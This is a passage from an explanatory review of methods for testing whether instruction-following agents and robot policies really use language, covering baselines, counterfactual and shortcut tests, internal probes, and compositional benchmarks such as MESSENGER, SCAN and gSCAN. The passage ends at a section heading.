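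Replacing words sometimes reveals more than hiding them. An agent that understands numbers should do worse with a wrong number than with a missing one. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the numbers in instructions for outdoor routes, two of the three agents did slightly better than with the original instructions.

### Blind baselines and human ceilings

Researchers can also train a separate agent that never receives instructions, instead of blanking a trained agent's instructions. This avoids unfamiliar input and shows how much success the other inputs allow. Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, argued that such baselines should remove each input in turn, because an agent may be able to do without images too. They retrained a Room-to-Room agent with zeros in place of the missing inputs. The table shows how often each version reached its destination in unfamiliar houses.

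| Inputs | Trained along the correct route | Trained along its own route |
|---|---|---|
| Images and instruction | 19.6% | 21.8% |
| Instruction only | 22.1% | 13.9% |
| Images only | 16.6% | 13.3% |
| Neither | 17.1% | 3.2% |
| Simple programmed rule | 16.3% | 16.3% |

All the trained agents also received their own previous action and the possible moves as input. The programmed rule was to pick a random direction and take up to five steps forward. In the first kind of training, the agent always moved along the correct route, regardless of its predictions. The agent without images did better than the full one, and an agent with neither input nearly matched it. In the second kind, the agent followed its own predictions and so saw more of each house, and the full agent performed better. Whether images helped therefore depended on the kind of training, even with the same benchmark and network.

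After the first kind of training, the full agent succeeded in 27.1% of episodes in familiar houses and 19.6% in unfamiliar ones. The programmed rule, which is the chance baseline, scores about 16% in both, so R is (19.6 − 16) / (27.1 − 16), or about 0.32. Without the correction for chance, the agent would seem to have kept 72% of its performance.

Such shortcuts also occur in synthetic language, but they are easier to remove there. In one set of program-written questions about simulated houses, Thomason and colleagues' text-only model answered 48.8% correctly, while always giving the most common answer scored 19.8%. Half of the answers to "What color is the bathtub?", for example, were "grey". In another set, whose designers had randomised the rooms to balance the answers, models with a single input scored between 41.7% and 43.5%. Giving only the most common answers scored 41.7%, and the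 full model scored 88.3%.

Researchers still use baselines of this kind. *Lost on Campus* (2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning and navigation, compares a vision-language model with a text-only version, with always giving the most common answer, and with guessing at random. The text-only version mostly scored close to chance on the diagnostic questions.

An agent's score should also be compared with how well people do. Zhu and colleagues report that people reached the destination on 86% of Room-to-Room routes, 94% of the longer indoor routes in RxR, and 92% of the street routes in Touchdown. The best agents at the end of 2021 scored 78%, 53% and 17%. People probably failed on some routes because the instructions were unclear or the controls were awkward, so the agent that scored 78% on Room-to-Room was much closer to the practical limit than to 100%. But even a human-level score would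 not show that an agent had reached its destinations the way people do.

### Changing the instruction or moving the objects

A counterfactual instruction names a different but feasible task in the same scene. In *Beyond Linear Decodability*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) built pairs of episodes with identical starting images and robot positions, but with instructions that differed in one respect, such as the colour of the target. Any systematic difference in behaviour within a pair must come from the instruction. A blind agent therefore fails this test, but a task-label agent passes if it knows both sentences.

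If the agent fails, it helps to know what it did instead. Fang and colleagues gave robot policies new instructions in familiar LIBERO scenes and counted how often each policy completed the new task and how often it completed the original training task. π0.5 completed the new task in 13.2% of trials and the original one in 60.9%. The second figure shows that the robot could usually act competently but did the wrong task. Without that figure, the low success rate might have meant that the new tasks were too hard for it.

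Fang and colleagues then removed the object used in the original task and gave the same new instructions. The average success rate of three policies rose from 20.0% to 40.0%. The policies must already have been able to carry out some of these instructions, but the familiar object had interfered. The remaining failures are harder to interpret, because a policy may never have been trained on the movement that the new task requires.

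Moving the objects while keeping the instruction catches agents that have linked a sentence to a place or a movement, including some that appear to use language on the blanking test. Guo and colleagues found that emptying the instructions cut π0.5's score for choosing the right target on spatial tasks from 99.1 to 16.0, which looks like heavy reliance on language. But swapping the objects with the instructions intact also cut its normal score by more than half. The same swap cut π0's score from 98.2 to 0.0, the same pattern as the task-label agent in the example.

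When a test changes the scene, interpreting the result depends on what a competent agent would do. Zhu and colleagues mirrored some of the photographs in their indoor routes, so that "turn left" now led the wrong way. Success fell by 30% to 59%, as it should for an agent that follows directions. When the researchers blotted out every object that the instructions mentioned, the agents still reached their destinations on more than 44% of Room-to-Room routes. The lowest score with normal images was about 50%, so the agents can't have relied much on finding the named objects.

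### Separating the choice from the movement

Fang and colleagues recorded whether the gripper touched the named object as well as whether the robot finished the task, because a robot that drops the correct cup has made a different mistake from one that lifts the wrong cup. In one set of tasks, π0 touched the right object in 70.9% of trials but finished the task in only 34.4%.

However, touching an object is weak evidence of choosing it. In the same trials, π0 touched the object from its original training task 37.1% of the time. The two figures add up to 108%, so it touched both objects in at least 8% of trials, perhaps by accident or after changing course. Guo and colleagues reserve a fifth of each score for stopping once the task is done, so a robot that tries everything on the table can't get full marks.

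### New combinations, synonyms and human wording

Holding out a combination of words is the only test in the example that would detect every kind of task-label agent, but the test's strength depends on the other objects present. A fourth agent might learn "red" and "green" but ignore "ball" and "box". It would score 100% in training, because colour alone always identifies the target there, and would match the compositional agent on the first three tests. When told to go to the green ball, it would succeed if the other object was a red ball but have to guess if the other object was a green box, so it would score 75%. With only red balls as the alternative, it would score 100% and be mistaken for a compositional agent.

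An agent can also fail this test for reasons other than language. If it has never seen a green ball, it may not recognize one. It helps to show the object in training without ever naming it as the target, and to check that the agent can perform the movement under a familiar instruction.

In a synonym test, unlike the counterfactual test, the agent's behaviour should stay the same when the wording changes. *Improving the Robustness to Variations of Objects and Instructions* (2021) describes a version that keeps the room and the required actions fixed and counts the tasks an agent completes under every wording and those it fails under every wording. Consistent failures probably have little to do with wording; for example, the agent may be unable to select an object inside a drawer it has just opened.

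An agent that ignores its instructions behaves the same way when a word is replaced with a synonym. Consistency across wordings is therefore evidence of language use only if the agent also responds differently to instructions with different meanings. Even then, an agent that met both "go to" and "move towards" in training may have memorised them as two codes for one behaviour. The synonym therefore has to be absent from the agent's reinforcement learning, so the test suits only agents that could have learned the word from earlier training on text.

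Instructions written by people come closest to real use, but they differ from synthetic ones in vocabulary, grammar, length and clarity all at once, so it's hard to tell which difference caused a failure. Success is good evidence that an agent can cope with such language in that setting. These tests still need baselines, because people also wrote the Room-to-Room instructions, and agents did well on those without seeing images.

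### Planting a shortcut

All of these tests check for a shortcut that may not exist. Researchers can also put a shortcut into the training data themselves, then break it and see what happens. Hoftijzer, Burghouts and Spreeuwers (2024) did this in *Language-Based Augmentation to Address Shortcut Learning in Object-Goal Navigation*, with an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The agent was given the name of an object, such as "bed", and had to find that object in a simulated house. It earned a reward for getting closer and a large bonus for success.

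In all 20 training houses, kitchens had red walls, bedrooms green and living rooms blue. The test houses had new layouts but the same furniture. With the usual wall colours, the agent found its target in 68% of episodes. When Hoftijzer and colleagues changed the wall colour in the target's room, it succeeded in only 30%.

That drop could mean that unfamiliar colours confused the agent. To check, the researchers compared two kinds of change. In the deceptive kind, another room took on the colour that the agent associated with its target. For example, if the agent was looking for the bed and associated it with green, the living room might be green. In the other kind, no room had the associated colour. Deceptive changes reduced performance more and made episodes shorter, because the agent went to the wrong room, failed to find its target and gave up without searching elsewhere. Without a misleading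 colour, it explored much more of the house. Confusion about unfamiliar colours would not explain this difference.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, planted a shortcut in a real robot's training data. They fine-tuned the policy π0 on demonstrations of two tasks, each filmed from its own camera position, then tested each task from the other position. The policy succeeded in 20% of trials. Human judges also scored how far it carried out the task that the camera position suggested, and gave it 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. After the researchers added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, that score fell to 0 and success rose to 75%.

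They explain the effect with a measure of how strongly an irrelevant factor, such as the camera position, predicts a relevant one, such as the instruction. If a dataset consists of two equally large parts that share no instructions and no camera positions, and the two factors vary independently within each part, the measure is:

Ī = 4 / (C + 4)

Here C is the sum, in bits, of the entropies of the instructions and the camera positions in each of the two parts. With one instruction and one position per part, C is 0 and Ī is 1, so the camera position completely determines the task. With four equally common instructions and four equally common positions in each part, C is 8 and Ī falls to one third. The third object lowers Ī in a different way, by appearing in both parts. If it makes up half of each part, the camera position carries half a bit of information about the instruction instead of one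 bit, and Ī falls from 1 to 0.4.

More variety can also lower success. In a simulator, Xing and colleagues raised the number of camera positions from two to ten but gave each task its own position, and success on the swapped pairings dropped to zero. They also found that policies stopped following the shortcut before they learned the correct behaviour, so for a while success stayed at zero and only the separate shortcut score showed that the policy had changed.

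A planted shortcut shows that an agent can learn a particular rule and that a test can detect it, but not which rules agents learn from ordinary training data. Hoftijzer and colleagues deliberately used few houses and made them look alike, which gave the agent little reason to learn a better rule than one based on wall colours.

The number of training runs also matters. Hoftijzer and colleagues tested their agent on 1,080 episodes under each condition, so the drop from 68% to 30% is far too large to be explained by chance differences between episodes. But they report no repeated training runs, and more episodes can't show whether a second agent, trained the same way from a different random start, would have learned the same rule. This is especially a problem when several rules earn full reward in training, because the reward doesn't favour any of them. If half of all runs produced a task-label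 agent and half a compositional one, three runs would all give the same result a quarter of the time, and ten runs about once in 500 times.

### Looking inside the network

Behavioural tests can cover only some of the situations an agent might meet, so some researchers examine its internal representations instead. In *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, Milano and Nolfi (2026) used BabyAI to test whether an agent that learns language through action organises its representations of sentences as language models do.

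Milano and Nolfi's agent learned by imitating a program that demonstrated the tasks, not from reward. It received 108 requests, made from six verb phrases ("go to", "move towards", "pick up", "escape from", "stay away" and "avoid"), three objects and six colours. The part of the network that processed language had no earlier training on text. Milano and Nolfi trained ten networks from different random starts. The networks completed up to 95% of the tasks that involved moving away from an object and 85% of the others, whichever synonym the request used.

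The agent turns each request into a vector. For each request, Milano and Nolfi listed the 15 requests with the most similar vectors, made the same list from another model's vectors, and calculated the share of requests that appeared on both lists. They compared the agent with three language models and BLIP, a model trained on images and captions. The average share, called precision@15, was between 0.70 and 0.73 according to the paper's abstract, but between 0.66 and 0.70 in its table of results. Random vectors scored 0.13. Milano and Nolfi see this as evidence that language, vision and action lead to partly shared semantic structures.

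A simpler explanation is that the requests share words, which alone could produce more alignment than Milano and Nolfi found. Five other requests differ from "go to the red ball" only in the verb phrase, two only in the object and five only in the colour. If two models simply placed requests with many words in common close together, these 12 would be on both models' lists of the 15 nearest requests, and precision@15 would be at least 12/15, or 0.80.

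Their results for shorter lists suggest the same. Agreement between the agent and the three language models was about 0.05 for the single nearest request, 0.25 for the nearest five, 0.46 for the nearest ten and 0.69 for the nearest 15. It grows almost in proportion to the length of the list, as it would if the agent and the language models shared a neighbourhood of roughly 21 requests but ordered the requests within it independently. Much of the meaning would show in that order. For example, "Go to the red ball" should be closer to "move towards the red ball" than to "avoid the red ball", although all three name the same object.

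Even a perfect match would be weak evidence about behaviour. Milano and Nolfi used all 108 requests in both training and the comparison, so the comparison included no new combinations. They acknowledge that similarity between representations doesn't directly show that two models use them for the same purpose. An agent could represent its instructions in a well-organised way and still choose its actions by looking only at the scene.

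Recent studies of robot policies suggest that a policy can encode an instruction without relying on it much. Researchers often test for encoded information with a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read it from a network's internal activity. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports that probes could identify the instructed target in policies whose actions, by an attention-based measure, depended relatively little on the instruction. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar gap in language-model agents. A probe could read how decisive an agent was about its next action, but editing the representation the probe read from didn't reliably change what the agent did.

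Internal evidence is more convincing when such an edit does change behaviour. Ji and colleagues studied policies that predict future video along with the robot's actions. They took a scene with two objects, A and B, and recorded the difference between the network's representations of the two, first when the instruction named A (D_A) and then when it named B (D_B). Since the image was the same, they could separate two components:

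I = (D_A − D_B) / 2 and U = (D_A + D_B) / 2

I is the part that reverses when the instruction changes. U is the part that stays the same, including the objects' appearance and any tendency to go for one of them. In one layer of OpenWAM, a policy that usually ignored new instructions, the average size of I was 3.4 and that of U was 26.1, so the instruction affected that layer only weakly.

Ji and colleagues then added 32 times I to the representation of the named object, without retraining. Success on a set of counterfactual picking tasks rose from 3.8% to 53.0%. Shifting the fixed component from the habitual object to the named one instead raised success to 50.8%. Both results support their explanation that a learned habit usually outweighs the instruction. However, the experimenters had to know where the named object was to edit its representation, so the policy didn't find its targets unaided.

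They also trained the policies to mark the named object in their internal representations, using existing images with new instructions but no new demonstrations. OpenWAM's success on the full set of counterfactual tasks rose from 5.1% to 65.1%, and I increased about fourfold while U fell slightly. In scenes not used for this training, OpenWAM still succeeded in 49.6% of trials. A stronger signal for the named object makes a policy more responsive to its instruction, but the policy could still be linking that signal to whole familiar phrases. Showing that it can build the signal from separate words requires testing it on combinations that were missing from training.

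## Can agents follow combinations of words they were never trained on?

Agents have been tested on withheld combinations of words since at least 2017, and the first ones did well. Hermann and colleagues used their room with two objects to teach an agent 40 shape words and 13 colour words, alone and in pairs such as "blue ladder", but withheld about a tenth of the possible pairs. In the test, both objects matched withheld pairs, so the agent couldn't find its target by ruling out a familiar object. It still learned to choose correctly. Another agent, trained only on pairs, needed fewer training episodes to pass the same test. Hermann and colleagues suggest this was because each two-word instruction gave it more information than a single word would.

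Other agents learned "larger" and "smaller" with ten shapes and applied them almost perfectly to five new ones. "Lighter" and "darker" carried over less reliably from seven colours to four others. Hermann and colleagues report all of this as learning curves averaged over the best five of 16 training settings, so the results show what such an agent can learn but not what it usually learns.

In *Interactive Grounded Language Acquisition and Generalization in a 2D World*, Yu, Zhang and Xu (2018) ran larger tests in a maze of 7 by 7 cells. Their agent followed commands, such as going to a spot near an object or between two objects. It also answered questions with a single word, and a programmed teacher supplied the right answers during training. In one test, they withheld half of the word pairs from training, so that "east" and "avocado", for example, might never appear in the same sentence.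 The agent succeeded at 84.3% of commands that contained a withheld pair, compared with 90.5% when nothing was withheld. In another test, half of the object words appeared only in answers during training, so the agent might have learned to name a watermelon without ever receiving a command that mentioned one. It succeeded at 85.2% of commands with such words.

The second result is largely due to the agent's design. Its network used each word as a detector for regions of the image, and used the same detector to produce answers and to interpret commands. Two comparison agents without this shared detector did far worse with new words. Their success rates fell by up to 80% even when Yu and colleagues withheld only one object word in eight.

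One of those comparison agents did much better on commands to go between two objects. It had learned to look for the pattern that a pair of objects makes in the image, so it didn't need to recognise either one. An agent that uses a shortcut can therefore do well on a zero-shot test (a test on something new without further training) if it can find the target without relying on the withheld words.

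### Lifting, putting and "not"

Hill and colleagues tested whether an agent could apply a verb to a noun it had only been trained on with another verb. The agent moved around a 3D room with two objects. To "find" a helicopter, it had to come within two metres and keep looking at the helicopter without picking it up. To "lift" a helicopter, it had to hold the helicopter more than half a metre up for two seconds. The agent was trained to find 43 objects but to lift only 31 of them. When told to lift the other 12, most of them vehicles, it did so almost perfectly.

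In a second version, the agent lifted every object during training, but only under instructions that named a colour, such as "lift a green object". It then had to lift objects by name, and again it was almost perfect. This version is a better test of language because the agent had already practised lifting every object, and only the instruction was new.

Hill and colleagues then added a bed and a tray. The agent learned to lift about 30 small objects and to put about 20 of them on the bed or the tray. It then put the other ten or so, which it had only learned to lift, in the right place with over 90% accuracy.

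An agent that treated whole sentences as task labels would have failed these tests. To pass, the agent had to use the noun to choose which object to approach and the verb to choose what to do there. The verbs made this fairly easy because, as Hill and colleagues point out, lifting takes much the same movement for every object in their simulator. Putting is a little more demanding, since the shape of the carried object affects whether it hits the headboard. By contrast, "open" calls for one movement with a door and another with a jar.

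The same kind of agent had much more trouble with "not". Hill and colleagues varied how many nouns followed "not" in training, then tested negated instructions with eight nouns that had appeared only in positive instructions. The table's last column gives R, the share of above-chance performance that the agent retained, where chance is 0.5.

| Nouns that followed "not" in training | Accuracy in training | Accuracy with other nouns | R |
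|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

The room held two objects, the named one and the correct one, so guessing would score 0.5. The agent scored only 0.40, so something was drawing it towards the named object. Hill and colleagues suspect it learned the rule "one of the other objects that followed 'not' in training". That can't be the whole explanation, because the rule gives no guidance about a new noun, and an agent following it would still score about 0.5.

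The agent probably learned to go to the named object from the positive instructions, because after "Find a teddy" it was always rewarded for going to the teddy. It may have learned to obey the six negated sentences used in training and otherwise go to whatever the noun named. An agent that always followed this rule would score 0 on negated sentences with new nouns. If it followed the rule in a fifth of trials and guessed in the rest, it would score 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40.

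Memorising the exceptions is easy with six nouns but harder with 100, so a general rule for "not" becomes more useful. The fall in training accuracy from 1.00 to 0.91 fits this explanation. But a longer list also makes a test object more likely to resemble a familiar one, and Hill and colleagues concede that their results could always be described as interpolation between training examples.

León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (2020), in *Systematic Generalisation of Temporal Tasks through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents may need far fewer examples to learn "not". They trained agents in grid worlds with a small formal language, in which a symbol after an object means "something other than this object". Each test room had one object that earned a reward and one that brought a penalty. Reliable instructions pointed to the first and deceptive instructions to the second. An agent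 that follows instructions should do much better with reliable ones, while an agent that ignores them should do equally well with both. The table gives results for negated instructions about new objects in one of the grid worlds, as multiples of a random walker's reward.

| Network that processes the image | Objects in training | Reliable instruction | Deceptive instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type used by Hill and colleagues | 6 | 3.52 | 3.49 |
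| Type used by Hill and colleagues | 20 | 3.09 | 1.26 |
| Matched to the grid | 6 | 2.20 | 0.44 |
| Matched to the grid | 20 | 4.40 | 0.14 |

The matched network divided the image along the edges of the grid's tiles, and with it six objects were enough. The first agent in the table earned more reward than the third when instructions were reliable, but it earned just as much when they were deceptive, so it was not using the negated instruction.

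The type of network that Hill and colleagues used learned "not" from 20 objects here, although it had barely beaten chance with 40 in their experiment. León and colleagues attribute the difference to a validation set, a third group of objects that they used to decide which stage of training to keep. Without one, an agent may continue training after it has started to memorise. The number of examples needed to learn "not" therefore depends on the network and on when training stops. These agents also had an easier task in one respect, because their instructions showed a picture of the object instead of its name. In a second grid world, where agents had to learn names, the matched network again needed only six objects. However, designers can match a network to a grid only because they know the tile size in advance, and real scenes have no tiles.

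### How much the world matters

Hill and colleagues also argue that agents generalise better in richer worlds. They first tested this with colours and shapes, comparing a 3D world with a flat grid world. Of 100 colour-shape pairs, they withheld four from training: red hat, green hat, red ice lolly and green ice lolly. The wrong object could share the target's colour or its shape, so the agent needed both words. Accuracy on the withheld pairs was 0.97 in the 3D world and 0.91 in the grid world. With only five agents in each world, that difference was not statistically significant.

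The difference was clearer when agents learned to put three objects on a bed and were then tested on seven others that they had only lifted.

| World | Accuracy in training | Accuracy with withheld objects |
|---|---|---|
| Grid world, seen from above | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Grid world, view centred on the agent | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| 3D room | 0.99 | 0.63 |

Centring the view made the training task harder to learn but improved performance on the test. It also hid part of the room, so Hill and colleagues tried a centred view wide enough to show the whole room. The agent with this wider view scored 0.64, which means the benefit came from the centring itself. An agent that always appears in the same place in its own view doesn't have to locate itself before working out where to go.

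These figures give only limited support to the idea that realism matters, since the agent in a flat grid with a centred view scored within three points of the agent in the 3D room. The number of training objects may matter more. In an earlier experiment, the 3D agent trained on about 20 objects and placed withheld objects with over 90% accuracy, compared with 63% when it trained on three. The comparison is rough because the earlier experiment also included a tray.

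Hill and colleagues then tested whether seeing objects from many angles helps. They trained an agent to walk to a named object, and a nearly identical network to say whether that object was on the left or the right in a single still image. On withheld colour-shape pairs, the agent scored 1.00 and the image network 0.80. The researchers attribute the gap to the agent's changing views, which act like extra training data. But the agent also learned from reward, while the image network learned from labelled answers, and that difference may matter too. In work on language models, *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) reports that rewarding only the final output improved performance on new combinations, compared with training on every word of a correct answer.

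Some of this recombination may not depend on language. In another grid world, Hill and colleagues placed four objects of one kind and four of another, and rewarded the agent for collecting only the right kind. One agent was given the name of that kind, such as "red square", while another received no words and had to try an object to find out. In episodes where the first pick was right, both agents did well above chance with new colour-shape pairs, and after enough training the gap between them almost disappeared. Success with a new pair such as "red hat" may therefore come partly from a visual system that treats colour and shape separately.

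Hill and colleagues conclude that systematic behaviour may emerge from varied experience, without special machinery for handling symbols. This was a notable claim because similar networks were then failing on SCAN, a text-only test of new command combinations. The negation results support it best, because the scores changed a great deal when only the number of training words changed. But Hill and colleagues say that their agent is far from fully systematic, and that they can't explain why it generalises when it does.

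### Quantities and positions

Most of these tests use nouns, colours and a few verbs. In *Human-Like Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Synthetic Environments*, Lin, Kumar and Tan (2025) trained agents on determiners and prepositions. In their 3D room, "few" means two or three objects, "many" means seven to nine, and "these" and "those" depend on how close the objects are to a figure of a man. The prepositions include "above", "behind" and "between". The agent has to walk to the correct one of four targets, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

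Agents trained until they succeeded in 80% of episodes. On a zero-shot test of withheld instructions, they then scored between 76.0% and 79.0% on determiners and about 76% on prepositions. Even the lowest of these scores gives an R of (76.0 − 25) / (80 − 25), or 0.93. For prepositions, agents that began with two or four and added the rest later reached 80%, while agents that started with all eight still hadn't learned the task after 3.5 million episodes and scored 24.8% on the test.

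The agents received each sentence as words in fixed slots, one each for the determiner, the colour and the shape, rather than as a string of words. This helped them somewhat, because they never had to work out which word described which.

The choice of wrong targets also allows a shortcut. Lin and colleagues withheld pairings of a determiner with a shape, such as "few" with "cube", from training. Of the three wrong targets, one has the right determiner but a random colour and shape, another has the right colour and shape but a different determiner, and the last is entirely random. An agent that ignored shape words would mainly be misled when the first wrong target happened to have the right colour, which should occur about one time in six. It would then have to guess, so it would succeed in roughly 90% of episodes overall. "Few black cubes" wouldn't be a new combination for this agent, because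 it would use only "few" and "black", which appeared together in training. The test scores can't rule out this shortcut, but counting which wrong targets the agents chose could.

Lin and colleagues also ran a few-shot test, which allows a little further training, on 160,000 longer instructions such as "a red cube above many black cubes". An agent that had already learned the prepositions trained for another 100,000 episodes with the longer instructions, then succeeded in 53% of test episodes. It can't have practised most of these instructions more than once or twice, so it must have reused something it had learned from other instructions.

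The agent may not have used the determiners. One of the three wrong targets differs from the right one only in its determiners, so an agent that understood the nouns, colours and prepositions perfectly but ignored determiners would have to guess between those two and score 50%. The 53% result is therefore weak evidence that the agent had combined the two kinds of word.

### Reading about a new game

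In *Zero-Shot Compositional Policy Learning via Language Grounding*, Cao, Wang and colleagues added descriptions to BabyAI. Unlike an instruction, a description tells the agent how the world works and leaves it to decide what to do. Coloured floor tiles can end the episode or reverse the agent's movements, and a text states which colour has which effect in the current episode. When they withheld some pairings of colour and effect from training, existing kinds of agent performed much worse on those pairings. An agent with an added mechanism for matching sentences to tiles did better.

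*Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan, 2021) makes the descriptions harder to ignore. In MESSENGER, a set of grid games, the agent has to collect a message and take it to a goal without touching an enemy. Twelve kinds of character, such as a mage, a dog and a plane, can play the message, the goal or the enemy. Two games can look identical and differ only in their manuals, which tell the agent who has which role. Crowd workers wrote more than 5,000 natural-language descriptions for the manuals, using several names for each character. In the test games, the message and the goal are each played by a character that never had that role in training.

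An earlier type of agent, txt2π, memorised the characters' roles. It won 98% of training games in the first stage, where characters stand still, and 94% in the second, where they move, but only 2.5% and 0.3% of the test games. Random play won 7.8% and 2.1% of training games. If the mage had always been an enemy or a goal in training, an agent relying on memory would still treat it as one of those when it had the message.

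Hanjie and colleagues designed their own agent, EMMA, to avoid this:

1. A pretrained language encoder turns each description into numbers. Its weights stay fixed throughout.
2. Each character's symbol on the grid selects the description that fits it best. The agent has to learn this matching, because it starts with no link between the symbol for a mage and the word "mage".
3. The network replaces the symbol with information from the selected description, such as "enemy".
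4. The policy chooses a move from the resulting map of roles.

The policy therefore only has to learn how to treat enemies, messages and goals, whichever entities fill those roles. EMMA won 85% of test games in each of the first two stages, compared with 88% and 95% of training games.

EMMA also had to learn some of the characters' names through reward. Some groups of characters always appeared together in training, so an agent could not match their names to their symbols by counting which words and symbols appeared together. It could only learn these names from what happened when it touched the characters. An agent that relied on counting won 85% of second-stage training games with mixed groups but only 22% of those with fixed groups. EMMA won 96% and 95%, respectively.

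EMMA also won 75% of second-stage test games in which the manual used names it had never encountered, probably because of its pretrained encoder rather than reward. Negation again caused trouble. When Hanjie and colleagues included descriptions like "the mage is not the message", EMMA won an average of 59% of second-stage test games, with a standard deviation of 33 points across three training runs, so evidently some runs handled "not" and others didn't.

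The third stage adds characters that look alike. A manual may describe two mages, a goal that flees and an enemy that chases the agent. The agent has to watch how they move to tell them apart. EMMA won only 10% of these test games. A version given the correct description for each character won 80%, so the difficulty lay in matching words to movements.

Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions*, took up this problem. Their agent, LED-WM, first learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next in a game, and then trains its policy on the model's predictions. To help it match words to movements, they calculate a number for each character at every step:

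D = (direction from the agent to the character) · (direction of the character's movement)

Both directions are vectors of length 1, so D is 1 if the character is moving straight away from the agent and −1 if it is moving straight toward the agent. LED-WM uses the character's symbol and the history of D to select a description. The table compares win rates in test games. CRL is an earlier method designed to stop agents from associating characters with fixed roles.

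| Player | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| txt2π | 2.5% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| EMMA | 85% | 85% | 10% |
| CRL | 88% | 76% | 32% |
| LED-WM | 100% | 51.6% | 35.0% |
| Expert human players | 98% | 98% | 84% |

Nguyen and Lee report higher win rates for EMMA in their comparison (88%, 95% and 22%), but those are from training games. EMMA also had the advantage of practising each stage before moving to the next. Without that practice, it won 45% of second-stage test games, slightly fewer than LED-WM.

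LED-WM's perfect score in the first stage shows that it could handle new roles and new wordings when the characters stood still. It did poorly in the second stage because the test games combined movements in new ways. Every training game in that stage has one character that chases the agent, one that flees and one that stays put, while a test game may have three that chase. LED-WM won 96.6% of another set of new games that kept the training combination, so it had learned to handle each kind of movement, but only within that combination.

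More varied training seems to help. Nguyen and Lee also trained LED-WM on MESSENGER-WM, a variant in which training games include several combinations of movements. In its hardest test, the groups of characters, their roles and their movements were all new. LED-WM averaged 1.16 points out of a possible 1.5. An agent that doesn't win can earn at most 0.5 points, for collecting the message, so LED-WM must have won at least 66% of these games.

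## Where does recombination fail, and does built-in structure repair it?

LED-WM could handle each kind of movement but did poorly when a game combined the movements in a new way. SCAN and gSCAN are benchmarks for studying such failures, and most of their tests withhold one kind of combination from training. Both use supervised learning, in which models learn to reproduce the correct actions for each command, so a failure can't come from the difficulty of finding rewards by trial and error.

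In SCAN, which Lake and Baroni introduced in 2018, a model turns written commands into sequences of actions, so "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. The commands don't refer to any world. Thirteen words form all 20,910 commands, and models do well when the test commands are a random sample. That proves little, because *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) points out that even 2% of this random split probably contains every simple command in every position. Models did worse on new combinations. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) describes two such tests. In one, models see "jump" only on its own in training and then have to carry out "jump twice". In the other, they train on "walk right" and "jump around left" but not on "jump around right".

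*A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) puts such commands into a grid of coloured circles, squares and cylinders. If the command is "walk to a red circle hesitantly" and the circle is two cells straight ahead, the model must output "walk, stay, walk, stay". An answer counts only if the whole sequence is right. The table compares the paper's first model, a standard network for text and images, with a general-purpose transformer from *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2021), trained on the same examples.

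| Missing from training | First model | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing except the exact layouts | 98% | 100% |
| The phrase "yellow square" | 55% | 100% |
| Red squares as targets | 24% | 99% |
| "Small" for circles of size 2 (of 4) | 35% | 99% |
| "Push" with squares of size 3 | 93% | 100% |
| Targets to the south-west | 0% | 0% |
| "Cautiously", except in one example | 0% | 0% |
| "Pull" together with "while spinning" | 23% | 22% |

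The first model's 35% on "small" overstates what it had learned. When a command also named the colour, the grid always held two circles of that colour, and the model succeeded 53% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed between them. Its 55% on "yellow square" is an average over three training runs with a standard deviation of 39 points, so the model must have learned very different rules in different runs. In a separate length test, it scored 95% on new examples with up to 15 actions but 2% on longer ones.

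Early remedies helped with some combinations but not others. GECA, which creates extra training examples by swapping phrases that occur in similar contexts, raised the score on red squares to 79% but lowered it on "yellow square" to 35%. *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN with Language Conditioned Embedding* (Gao, Huang and Mooney, 2020) describes a model with built-in comparisons between objects, weighted according to the instruction. Qiu and colleagues report that this model averaged 87% on "small", though its results varied widely between runs.

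The transformer did better, although it has no part designed for gSCAN. It uses cross-modal attention, in which the network's representations of the words and the grid influence each other. When Qiu and colleagues removed this attention, the score on red squares fell from 99% to 32%.

The transformer failed the three tests for different reasons. In the south-west test, the commands are familiar and only the target's position is new. The transformer reached the correct row or column in nearly 80% of cases but never both, so it had trouble producing an unfamiliar sequence of moves. The "cautiously" test requires learning a word from a single example, which Fodor and Pylyshyn would not count as systematicity. Even with 50 examples, the first model scored only 5%.

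Only the "pull while spinning" test is a clear failure to recombine words. "Pull" and "while spinning" each appeared in more than 66,000 training examples, but never together. The transformer ended up in the right place 88% of the time, so it usually identified the object but failed to combine the verb with the adverb. Gao and colleagues' model had the best score in the comparison, 34%. All these scores date from 2021 or earlier, so they don't show what current models can do.

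A design that improves one kind of recombination can worsen another. Qiu and colleagues created new commands about positions, such as going to a blue square north of a red circle, and tested a transformer on them with and without cross-modal attention. When "south west of" was missing from training, the transformer scored 50% with cross-modal attention and 87% without it. When yellow squares had never been the target in training, it scored 50% with cross-modal attention and only 11% without it.

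Small networks trained on SCAN still had similar problems in 2024 and 2025. *Compositional Generalization Across Distributional Shifts with Sparse Tree Operations* (2024) reports that transformers did poorly on new uses of words, longer sequences, and tests whose combinations differ as much as possible from those in training. A network with built-in operations on tree structures did well on many of SCAN's tests. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) reports that GECA reached 82% on the "jump" and "around right" tests but stayed below 52% on the maximally different combinations.

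A transformer has the capacity to represent the rules for parsing SCAN's commands, but ordinary training may not find them. *ALTA* (2024) presents a program that parses these commands and compiles into a transformer with 13 attention heads.

### What coverage costs

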